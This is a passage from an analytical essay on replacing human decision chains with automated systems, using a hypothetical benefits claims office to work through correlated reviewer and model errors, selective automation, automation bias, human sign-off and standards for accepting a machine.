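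The comparison so far covers only two human chains. In a third, two caseworkers read every claim and another decides the 20.8% on which they disagree. This chain approves a claim if at least two of the three would, which has probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). It approves 97.2% of eligible claims and 10.4% of ineligible ones, for 224 wrongful refusals and 208 wrongful approvals. It makes fewer errors of both kinds than the machine, so it is better at every ratio. It needs about 2.2 readings per claim.

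Sah and Stiglitz show that an organisation of fallible people can get as close to perfect decisions as it likes if it has enough layers of the right kind, limited only by the cost of reviewing. This is correct within their model, but it depends heavily on the assumption that people make mistakes independently.

### Reviewers who rely on each other

Two caseworkers in the same office will often make the same mistake, because they read the same confusing forms, learned the rules from the same trainer and have the same document missing from the file. The correlation between their decisions, *r*, is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always decide alike. A chain that requires two signatures then approves *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*) of the cases, and one that reviews refusals approves *p*(2 − *p*) − *rp*(1 − *p*). As *r* rises, both approval rates move towards *p*, the rate for a single caseworker.

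| Correlation | Two-signature chain: wrongful refusals, approvals | Review-of-refusals chain: wrongful refusals, approvals | Ratios at which the machine is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,520 and 80 | 80 and 720 | 1.45 to 4 |
| 0.3 | 1,304 and 176 | 296 and 624 | 1.23 to 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 1,160 and 240 | 440 and 560 | 1 to 11 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the review of refusals makes 1,000 errors, as many as the machine. Above about 0.89, the machine does less harm than either chain at any ratio. An office that knows only its caseworkers' individual error rates therefore can't tell how good its chain is. It needs to have pairs of people decide the same sample of claims separately, or test the whole chain.

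A supervisor who doesn't read everything has the same effect as correlated mistakes. If she signs half the approvals unread, the two-signature chain makes 1,160 wrongful refusals and 240 wrongful approvals, the same as at a correlation of 0.5. Reviewing refusals only on appeal, as many real chains do, also has this effect. If half of the refused claimants appeal, the chain makes 440 wrongful refusals and 560 wrongful approvals.

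*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) reports on observers who watched nurses at a children's hospital give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of them. A second nurse almost always checked, but only 36 of those checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the check, such as the dose the first had worked out.

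Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between these mandatory checks and fewer errors, but the comparison was limited because only 231 of the doses lacked a complete check. The results are consistent with anything from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher. When nurses double-checked voluntarily, the odds of an error were 29% lower. People may check properly when they think a check is worthwhile, or careful nurses may be more likely to volunteer. A hospital that spends over six minutes on each check should want better evidence that the checks work.

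Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, conclude from earlier reviews that there is no good evidence that double-checking reliably improves patient outcomes. They also warn that each nurse may leave the responsibility to the other, and that a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one.

Second readers do somewhat better in laboratory experiments. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested for social loafing, which is when people put in less effort because they share a task. Participants searched images for rare targets, as radiologists do with mammograms, either alone or in pairs, one after the other. The second inspectors didn't loaf when the first inspectors' marks were hidden, but they searched for significantly less time when they could see the marks. Even so, the pairs found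 more targets than people working alone.

Cymek's experiments suggest that a second reader usually helps, though less than the formulas predict. Each experiment involved about 60 people, mostly in short laboratory sessions, and a supervisor who has signed thousands of claims may have developed worse habits. In an earlier study that Cymek describes, two people monitoring an automated chemical plant at the same time each checked less than someone working alone, and together they checked no more than one person would have.

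A chain can be worse than one careful person if the first person also relaxes. Suppose the caseworker starts passing 40% of ineligible claims to the supervisor instead of 20%, expecting her to catch them, and the supervisor reads only half of the claims she receives. The office then pays 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 24% of ineligible claims, or 480 a year. A caseworker working alone, who knew nobody would check her work, would have paid 400.

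The obvious remedy is to hide the first decision from the second reader, but she can often infer it. If an office sends her only refusals, she knows that every file she receives has already been refused. The same thing happens when insurance software approves the easy requests and sends the rest to clinicians. Stacie Sutter, an executive at a company that handles billing for medical providers, points out in TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* that the software decides which requests are at risk of refusal. An office could mix some approved cases into the pile so that the second reader can't infer the first decision from the fact that she received a file.

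### Models that make the same mistakes

An organisation that replaces its chain with software may also want to replace the second signature by having one model check another. If the second model is a copy of the first and errs on exactly the same claims, it will approve every claim the first approved, and the office will still pay 14% of ineligible claims. If the two models erred independently, the office would pay 0.14², or about 2%.

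Copies of one model give nearly identical verdicts. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) extended Sah and Stiglitz's model to correlated errors and tested it on 28 language models. The models gave yes-or-no verdicts on factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to questions that people often get wrong. Each model judged every item several times, with some randomness in its answers. The median correlation between runs of the same model was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Taking the majority verdict of three runs barely reduced the harm from errors.

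Buying the second model from another company may not make its errors more independent of the first model's. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same one.

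If the claims office's two machines had a correlation of 0.56, they would together approve 0.0196 + 0.56 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 8.7% of ineligible claims. The second signature would still cut wrongful approvals from 280 to about 174, but it would also raise wrongful refusals from 720 to about 1,008.

Better models don't solve this problem and may make it worse. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This figure doesn't apply directly to a claims office, because two machines that are both wrong about a yes-or-no question always give the same answer. The relevant measure there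 is how often they are wrong about the same claims.

Hossain and colleagues found decent evidence that the correlation doesn't arise merely because good models get the easy cases right and so make mistakes only on hard ones. When they tried to adjust for difficulty, measured by how often weaker models failed, the correlation hardly changed. However, the questions that are hard for weak models may not be the ones that are hard for strong models.

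Researchers often describe the problem in terms of "effective votes". If *n* models have an average error correlation *r*, the panel is worth roughly

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, and independence would have made that about 0.02%. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so part of the 9.1% may be reasonable disagreement. An office that treats unanimous approval by several models as near certainty would still be making a serious mistake.

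A panel's majority vote can even be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product labels for online shops, a panel of 21 versions of the judge outperformed every one of them, even though the 21 were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

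Li and Hai's model puts a limit on what more voters can do. If each voter is right with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between the underlying scores that produce their verdicts, even an infinitely large majority vote is wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For openly available models from different families, they measured *ρ* at about 0.6. A single model that is 80% accurate errs 20% of the time, and infinitely many such models would still err about 14% of the time. Sah and Stiglitz's perfect organisation is therefore out of reach for a panel of current models, however little each one costs to run.

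The relative harm of the two kinds of error still matters when errors are correlated. Li and Hai also used it to choose how many approvals to require, as in the thresholds above. Compared with a simple majority, this reduced harm on their scale from 60.25 to 52.50, even when they wrongly assumed independence. Accounting for the correlations reduced it further, to 50.77. An office that can do only one of these should weigh the two kinds of error.

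People's errors appear to be more independent of each other than models' errors are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three older models' forecasting errors and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. Kohli estimates that human panels contain about twice as many effective votes as the panel of models. Both comparisons involve people who never worked together, so they probably overstate the independence of caseworkers who share a trainer and a supervisor.

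A model's errors also overlap less with people's than with other models'. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and models on spotting AI-generated images and found a correlation of 0.66 to 0.84 between models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model. This is an argument for mixed chains, in which a person and a machine check each other.

### Errors that fall on different people

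Correlated errors also affect who gets a second chance. Of the 800 eligible people one caseworker refuses, an independent colleague would approve 720 if they applied again. The machine would refuse the same 720 people every time unless their files changed.

The same thing can happen across a whole market. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers chose independently and at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank real CVs, about 20% got none. Some of those people were presumably unsuited to the job, and 20 excellent recruiters would have rejected them too, so 0.3% is too low a baseline for judging the models. But a suitable applicant whom the models misjudge has no other employer to try.

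Kim and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which two of them, Peng and Garg, argue that this is not bad for applicants overall, because employers still fill about the same number of jobs and applicants whom every employer wants have more choice about where to work. This is plausible for the average applicant, but it doesn't help those who are always refused.

Errors can also move from one group to another while the total falls. Suppose 9,000 of the claims office's 10,000 claims come from long-term residents and 1,000 from recent immigrants, with 80% of each group eligible. The caseworker treats both groups alike. The machine is better on ordinary paperwork but often misreads foreign documents, so it refuses 25% of eligible immigrants and about 7.2% of eligible long-term residents. It wrongly approves 14% of ineligible claims in each group.

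| Group | Wrongful refusals, caseworker → machine | Wrongful approvals, caseworker → machine | All errors, caseworker → machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term residents | 720 → 520 | 360 → 252 | 1,080 → 772 |
| Recent immigrants | 80 → 200 | 40 → 28 | 120 → 228 |
| Everyone | 800 → 720 | 400 → 280 | 1,200 → 1,000 |

The totals are the same as before, but the machine wrongly refuses money owed to 200 fewer long-term residents and 120 more immigrants than the human chain does. It therefore does less harm at every relative weighting of the two kinds of error only if a wrongful refusal is equally bad whoever receives it.

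The argument for accepting the machine is that the harm to the 200 matters too. If the office keeps the caseworker to protect the immigrants, it will wrongly refuse 80 more people a year than it has to, and it should be able to explain to them why. Keeping the existing chain is also a choice about who bears the errors.

Another argument is that a machine at least applies the same rule to everyone. Barnes said of the Philadelphia tool that someone might dislike being on high-risk probation but would know that the decision "was made the same way for everybody", which he considered fairer than depending on whether a probation officer happens to dislike him. Consistency does remove that kind of luck, but the tool's predictors included ZIP code, so two people with identical records could get different scores because they lived in different neighbourhoods. The claims office's machine also applies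 one rule to every document, and that rule works badly on foreign ones.

The argument against the change is that the people it harms are not the people it helps, and nobody compensates them. They may also have more to lose. If a wrongful refusal harms an immigrant without savings or family nearby more than 1.67 times as much as it harms a long-term resident (200/120), the machine's wrongful refusals do more total harm than the caseworker's did, even though there are fewer of them. The reduction in wrongful approvals could still outweigh this extra harm, depending on how harmful a wrongful approval is compared with a wrongful refusal.

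Immigrants who learn that the office refuses a quarter of valid claims like theirs may stop applying, and the claims they don't make would not appear in its error figures. The trade-off may also be illegal, because many countries restrict rules that disadvantage a protected group without good justification.

On balance, the objections are strong enough that the office shouldn't accept the machine on its totals alone. It should count errors separately for each group the machine might treat differently, with a large enough sample of each. A random sample of 1,000 claims would include only about 80 eligible immigrants, enough to notice a rise in their error rate from 10% to 25% but not a smaller one.

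The office may also not have to choose between the two groups. If caseworkers kept deciding the immigrants' claims and the machine decided the rest, the office would make 892 errors a year. That is fewer than if caseworkers or the machine decided every claim, and neither group would be worse off than before.

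## Choosing which steps to automate and which to leave to people

Keeping the immigrants' claims with caseworkers and giving the rest to the machine is only one way to divide the work. The claims office could also choose from these arrangements:

- The machine decides every claim alone.
- The machine advises, and a caseworker who has read the file decides.
- The machine decides the claims it is confident about and passes the rest to caseworkers, which is known as selective automation.
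- The machine gathers the information, for instance by interviewing the claimant, and a caseworker decides.
- The machine proposes a decision on every claim, and a caseworker signs it or changes it.

A caseworker who receives advice still has to make a decision, while one who receives a proposal only has to click.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual labels for the person's role. Someone "in the loop" approves each decision, someone "on the loop" monitors and handles exceptions, and someone "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The labels don't describe how attentive the person is.

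### Letting the machine decide the easy claims

Suppose 60% of the office's claims are easy and 40% are hard. Caseworkers get 4% of the easy claims and 24% of the hard ones wrong, which averages to their usual 12%. The machine gets 3% of the easy ones wrong. The office lets it decide those 6,000 claims and gives the other 4,000 to caseworkers.

A supplier might predict the new error rate by combining the machine's 3% with the caseworkers' 12%:

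0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 12% = 6.6%.

That would nearly halve the office's errors, but the 12% is an average over all claims, and the caseworkers no longer get the easy ones. On the claims they do get, they err 24% of the time, so the true figure is

0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 24% = 11.4%.

The office makes 1,140 errors instead of 1,200. If nothing else changes, the overall error rate falls by the share of claims the machine handles, multiplied by how much lower its error rate is than people's on those claims. Here the machine handles 60% of claims with an error rate one percentage point lower, so the overall rate falls by 0.6 percentage points. People rarely get easy claims wrong, so automating them can save a lot of work without preventing many errors.

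The machine's 10% overall error rate implies that it errs on 20.5% of the hard claims (820 of 4,000). It beats the caseworkers on those too, and by more than on the easy ones. The office would make fewer errors if it reversed the usual split and gave the machine the hard claims. A machine's confidence in its decision indicates how likely that decision is to be right, but the office needs to know whether a caseworker would be more likely to be right.

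The usual split can still be the better choice if caseworkers spend the time they save on hard claims. If the extra time cuts their error rate on those claims from 24% to 18%, the office makes 900 errors, fewer than the machine would make alone.

| Who decides | Errors on easy claims | Errors on hard claims | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers decide everything | 240 | 960 | 12% |
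| Machine decides easy claims, caseworkers hard ones | 180 | 960 | 11.4% |
| Caseworkers decide easy claims, machine hard ones | 240 | 820 | 10.6% |
| Machine decides everything | 180 | 820 | 10% |
| Machine decides easy claims, caseworkers hard ones with more time | 180 | 720 | 9% |

The caseworkers have to get their error rate on hard claims below 20.5% to beat the machine alone, and below 15.5% to beat the review-of-refusals chain, which makes 800 errors.

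Automating the easy claims may also free less than 60% of the caseworkers' time. If a hard claim takes three times as long as an easy one, the easy claims use only a third of their hours, and each hard claim can get 50% more time. Before buying the system, the office can test whether the extra time reduces errors by giving a few caseworkers a lighter load of hard claims. If it plans to cut staff instead, it should expect an error rate of 11.4% or worse, since handling only hard claims all day is tiring.

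This assumes that someone can tell which claims are easy. Usually the machine sorts them by a confidence score. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied systems in which one model writes an answer and another scores it. An answer that scores above a threshold goes out without human review, and the first model can try several times before the system passes the task to an expert. They prove that a stricter threshold doesn't always make the released answers more accurate, so an office can't assume that a high threshold is safe.

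Their remedy is to test the possible thresholds before launch. The organisation runs the system on pilot tasks, picking a threshold at random for each, and experts check the answers that pass. For each rule, meaning a combination of threshold and number of attempts, a statistical test then gives the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were at the organisation's limit. With only one rule to test and a limit of 5%, 59 correct answers in a row are enough for 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Testing many rules at once requires stronger evidence for each. The organisation then picks the approved rule that automates the most work.

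Cho and Sun tried this on questions about financial reports, with a 5% limit. As experts checked more answers, the share of questions the system could handle alone rose from 2.5% to about 24%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules, which released answers with consistently high scores, either exceeded the limit or automated at most 1.3% of the questions. A supplier who promises to automate 60% of an office's claims should have to provide this kind of evidence.

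The mix of claims can change after launch. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) have people review every decision for which the machine's confidence is below a threshold, along with a random sample of the rest. Each error in the random sample raises the threshold sharply, so that people review more. Each error in the required reviews lowers it slightly. Over time, this keeps the share of the machine's errors that nobody reviews close to a chosen target, even if the cases change.

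The guarantee covers only errors in cases that nobody reviewed, because Gibbs and colleagues assume that a reviewer corrects every error she sees. In the claims office, 180 of the machine's 1,000 errors are on easy claims, which would not be reviewed. If reviewers were perfect, those would be the office's only errors, a rate of 1.8%, but with its actual caseworkers the rate is 11.4%.

### When people and machines work on the same case

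People working with a machine's advice do worse, on average, than the better of the two would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured people alone, a machine alone and the two together. It expressed differences in standard deviations so that it could compare tasks with different scoring. The pairs beat people alone by 0.64 but did worse than the better partner by 0.23.

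The result depended heavily on whether the people or the machine performed better alone. When the people were better, the pair outperformed both, beating the people by 0.46. When the machine was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the machine's alone. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the machine 73%, and the two together 69%. On identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the machine 73%, and the two together 90%. These results fit the explanation, but the analysis didn't test it directly.

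Those experiments ended in mid-2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update by the same researchers, covers generative AI and includes 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some entries are probably wrong. But such mistakes are unlikely to have reproduced the earlier analysis's pattern by chance.

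An office that only compares caseworkers who get the machine's advice with those who don't will therefore probably see an improvement, but it may never learn that the machine alone would have done better. The averages are a reason to test all three arrangements (caseworkers alone, caseworkers with advice, and the machine alone), but they are a poor substitute for those tests because results vary widely between experiments.

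In one forecasting contest, adding a person's judgement made a strong model less accurate. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked language models, 346 managers and three investors with MBAs to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money, while the fundraising was still under way. The best model's ranking correlated at 0.74 with the final ranking, and the best investor's at 0.45. Combining those two rankings gave a correlation of 0.67.

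Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap", in which a person's final review adds noise to a model's better judgement. But they combined the investor's and the model's rankings afterwards, and the investor never saw the model's reasoning and couldn't object to a particular pick. A blend that gave the investor less weight might also have performed better. The contest gives good reason not to average a strong forecaster with a weak one, but less reason to stop people from working with the model.

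People can also give a machine too little weight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in one radiology experiment, AI predictions didn't raise average performance because the radiologists discounted them. Telling staff to be more sceptical of the machine will therefore help some offices and harm others.

In the newer studies, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only an association, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. A large trial in recruitment provides more direct evidence on one way of dividing the work.

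### A machine that gathers the facts

Most studies comparing formulas with experts test how well they weigh facts that someone has already collected. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested AI for collecting the facts. Working with a recruitment firm, they randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Applicants also took a standardised test. In all cases, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to offer the job.

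The main comparison in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) covers the 53,660 applications that went straight to a human or an AI interviewer. Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants the AI interviewed and 8.70% of those a person interviewed, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. About 60% of the firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* (2026).

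Retention rose by more than offers did, which suggests that recruiters weren't simply more lenient towards people they hadn't met. If they had been, the additional offers should have gone to weaker candidates, and retention should have risen by less than offers. In a later version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

By the researchers' definition, 42% of the AI's interviews were comprehensive, compared with 39% of the human ones. Among the applicants they surveyed, 3.3% in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% in the human group. Technical problems affected 7% of the AI's interviews, and 5% of applicants ended the conversation because they didn't want to talk to a machine. Among applicants who had a choice, 78% picked the AI, and those with lower test scores were more likely to pick it.

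Automating the interview also changed the step left to people. When the AI did the interview, recruiters relied less on the interview score and more on the language test. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, they also took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, although they no longer had to conduct them.

The trial is strong evidence for automating a structured interview that a firm repeats thousands of times, but senior hiring may be different. It had no group in which a machine made the final decision, so it doesn't show whether the recruiters' judgement added anything. The firm in the trial had no role in the analysis, though Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

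A machine that gathers facts can also check them. In another hiring experiment, *Better Together* (2025) found that about 21% of the candidates who completed an AI interview had listed a required technical skill in which the AI gave them the lowest rating. The claims office might also gain from a machine that gathers and checks facts, because some of its wrongful refusals happen when nobody asks the claimant for a missing document. A better decision-maker working from the same incomplete file would refuse those claims too.

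### Judges with and without a risk score

To find out whether advice helps, an evaluator needs to compare the person alone, the person with the machine and the machine alone. For bail decisions, selective labels make all three hard to measure. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) address part of this problem by randomising whether the judge sees the advice. They applied their method to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history.

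Because the split was random, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would have behaved well if released. Suppose that 60% of all defendants are released and behave well when the judge doesn't see the score, and 63% when she does. The share given unnecessary bail must then have fallen by about three points, and the evaluator can calculate this change without knowing how much unnecessary bail there was to begin with. The change in wrongful releases is easier to calculate, because the court sees what released defendants do.

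Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the score did not significantly change the judge's error rate. It raised the judge's agreement with the score's recommendations by only about 6 percentage points, so it was unlikely to affect the error rate much.

Because of selective labels, the results of using the score alone can only be estimated as a range, but the range was narrow enough to show that the score would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge did. Llama 3, a 2024 language model given the same facts, would also have imposed more. If the concern is missed court dates, the judge was the better choice as long as an unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as harmful as a wrongful release.

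These results were interim and concern a simple points system and a language model that is now several generations old. They don't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that an algorithm trained on New York's own bail records could beat the city's judges.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges decide from paper files without a hearing. The Utah judges were much harsher than the score, whereas the Wisconsin judge had been more lenient. In 52.7% of the cases they decided without seeing the score, the Utah judges imposed cash bail although it recommended release. When they saw the score, the share fell to 46.1%. The same tool can therefore push one court towards jail and another towards release, so a good result in one place is little evidence of how the tool will do in another.

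Whether the Utah judges' decisions improved depends on how much harm bail does. Imai and colleagues also note that a risk score predicts only what a defendant will do if released. Bail achieves little if the defendant would reoffend either way, and it does harm if it makes him more likely to reoffend. They propose scores that account for what would happen under each decision, and show that how heavily each harm is weighted can change which arrangement is judged best.

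A short trial may also miss changes in how people use advice. Judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations at first but gradually returned to their earlier practice, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

### When a signature is a real check

Many organisations settle on having the machine propose and a person sign, because this appears to combine a machine's accuracy with a human safeguard. Its value depends on two numbers. If the claims office's machine proposes all 10,000 decisions, 1,000 will be wrong and 9,000 right. Let the caseworker change a share *d* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the right ones. The office then makes

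1,000 × (1 − *d*) + 9,000 × *f*

errors. Her review helps only if *d* is more than nine times *f*.

If she signs every proposal without reading it, the office makes 1,000 errors, as it would without her. If she ignores the proposals and decides every claim herself, making mistakes unrelated to the machine's, then *d* is 88%, *f* is 12% and the office is back to 1,200 errors. She is most useful if she changes few proposals and chooses them well. Changing 40% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones would leave 780 errors, slightly fewer than the review-of-refusals chain makes.

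Doing that usually requires knowing something the machine doesn't, or having time to find it out. A reviewer who sees only the machine's data can't correct an out-of-date record like the one that may have led to the strike on the Iranian school. The task also gets harder as machines improve. If a machine is right 98% of the time, *d* has to be more than 49 times *f*.

A well-known account of sign-off going wrong comes from military targeting. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes a US Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic of the Maven system. He ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. One person reviewing all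 5,000 around the clock would have 17 seconds for each, while fifty people working eight-hour shifts would have nearly five minutes.

One man's account doesn't show how common this is, and repeated acceptance doesn't prove carelessness. The useful caseworker above changes 40% of wrong proposals and 2% of right ones, but she still accepts 94% of what she sees, so an office can't tell her from someone who isn't reading by looking at acceptance rates alone. The targeter's admission that he didn't know the reasons for what he was accepting is more worrying.

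Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can make people follow bad advice, or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

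Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors with unaltered advice. They named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the doctors given altered advice must have been right on about 62% of the altered ones. So they resisted bad advice more often than they followed it, but the errors still lowered their accuracy a lot. No group worked without AI, so we can't tell from the trial whether the doctors would have been better off without it. The advice was also wrong in half the cases, which would be rare for a real system.

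In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but about 7% of the time, bad AI advice led an expert to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these changes more frequent, though it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

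People are also less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction takes extra work, according to an experiment with 2,784 participants described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Many claims systems require one click to accept a proposal but a written justification to change it.

Laboratory studies may exaggerate this bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the strongest evidence for it came from paid online participants, who had little reason to care about the task, or from experts doing something outside their usual work. When experts did their real job, the bias was much weaker or absent. This is more reassuring about a doctor with one difficult patient than about a clerk on her two-hundredth routine claim of the day, whose incentives may be closer to those of the online participants.

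### Rules that require a human

Many laws and policies respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), the legal scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that oversight policies for government algorithms work as rubber stamps in practice. People are poor at the monitoring these policies assign them. Green also argued that the policies do harm, because they make faulty algorithms look safe and let agencies blame the person who signed off. On this view, ineffective oversight is worse than none, because without it somebody might have examined the algorithm more closely.

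An organisation can design and test human oversight like any other step. Making people decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces overreliance, although *Cybernetic and Epistemic* notes that people like and trust such designs less. Explanations can increase overreliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easier than working it out from scratch, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). This favours showing a claims caseworker the exact payslip and line that led to a refusal, rather than a paragraph of reasoning.

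Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes recording what each review achieves. The reviewer may correct a machine's error, accept one, change an answer that was right, or refer an unclear case to someone else. An office can calculate its *d* and *f* from the first three outcomes. It could collect these by re-deciding a sample of signed claims, or by giving reviewers some proposals it knows to be wrong, as airport scanners occasionally show security staff images of fake weapons. Lonkar offers a framework but no data, so we don't yet know how many real reviewers would pass.

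Green is right to criticize rules that require only a person's presence, and better design doesn't fix those rules, because an agency can comply with them without adopting it. The reply is also right that a signature can be worth having. Both points support requiring anyone who relies on human review to show that it catches enough of the machine's errors to outweigh the right answers it overturns. An office whose reviewers fail that test shouldn't count their signatures as a safeguard until they pass. It could give them more time, send them fewer and better-chosen cases, or have them telephone claimants instead.

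## Deciding how much better the machine must be

Once an office has measured its decision chain and chosen which steps to automate, it has to decide what error rate is good enough. It should do this before it sees any test results, because people who have seen them tend to pick the standard that supports what they already wanted to do. If a machine narrowly beats the average caseworker, for example, its supplier will want to compare it with the average, while the caseworkers' union will want to compare it with the best caseworkers.

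### Five standards

Many people would accept a machine that decides better on average than the existing chain. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took roughly this view in 2017. The average matters because it determines how many people get a wrong decision, but error rates can vary a lot within the chain. Suppose the claims office has ten caseworkers with equal caseloads. Seven are careful and get 9% of claims wrong, and three rush and get 19% wrong. Together they average 12%, so the machine's 10% is an improvement overall, but it raises the error rate from 9% to 10% for the 70% of claimants who would have had a careful caseworker. If the office gave the machine only the rushed caseworkers' claims, there would be 930 errors a year, compared with 1,000 if the machine decided every claim.

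A cheaper machine might only have to be no worse than the human chain it replaces. Medical researchers use this standard in non-inferiority trials, often because a new treatment costs less or is easier on the patient. "No worse" has to mean "worse by no more than a small margin", since no test can show that two error rates are identical. An office that replaced its system five times and accepted a one-point loss each time could go from 12% errors to 17% without failing a test. It can prevent this by always comparing the new system with the original chain. The way the standard divides gains and losses is harder to justify, because the office keeps the savings while claimants bear any extra errors.

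The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a stricter standard, the safety of careful and competent human drivers. This seems reasonable, since no country licenses learners just for driving better than an average that includes drunk drivers. The decision is harder when a machine, like the claims office's, is worse than a careful caseworker but better than what claimants get now. If the office rejects it and changes nothing else, it will make 200 more errors a year than it would with the machine.

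In surveys, many people want machines to be several times better than humans. A large margin allows for problems that the test missed, such as a type of case too rare to appear in the sample. But requiring a fixed multiple can let in a bad machine or keep out a useful one. If the machine had to be four times better, an office that gets 40% of claims wrong could buy one that gets 10% wrong, while an office that gets 1% wrong would have to turn down one that halved its errors.

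Aviation regulators require that a system failure capable of destroying an airliner be "extremely improbable", which by convention means no more than about one in a billion flight hours. This near-perfect standard is sensible when errors are catastrophic and engineers can prevent them with backup systems, but it makes little sense for benefit claims. A review panel that is itself wrong 5% of the time couldn't verify that a machine errs on only one claim in a thousand, and caseworkers would still get 12% of claims wrong while the office waited for proof.

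The claims office could turn the five standards into these limits on total errors.

| The machine must be | Errors allowed per year | Does the machine (1,000 errors) pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the average caseworker | Fewer than 1,200 | Yes |
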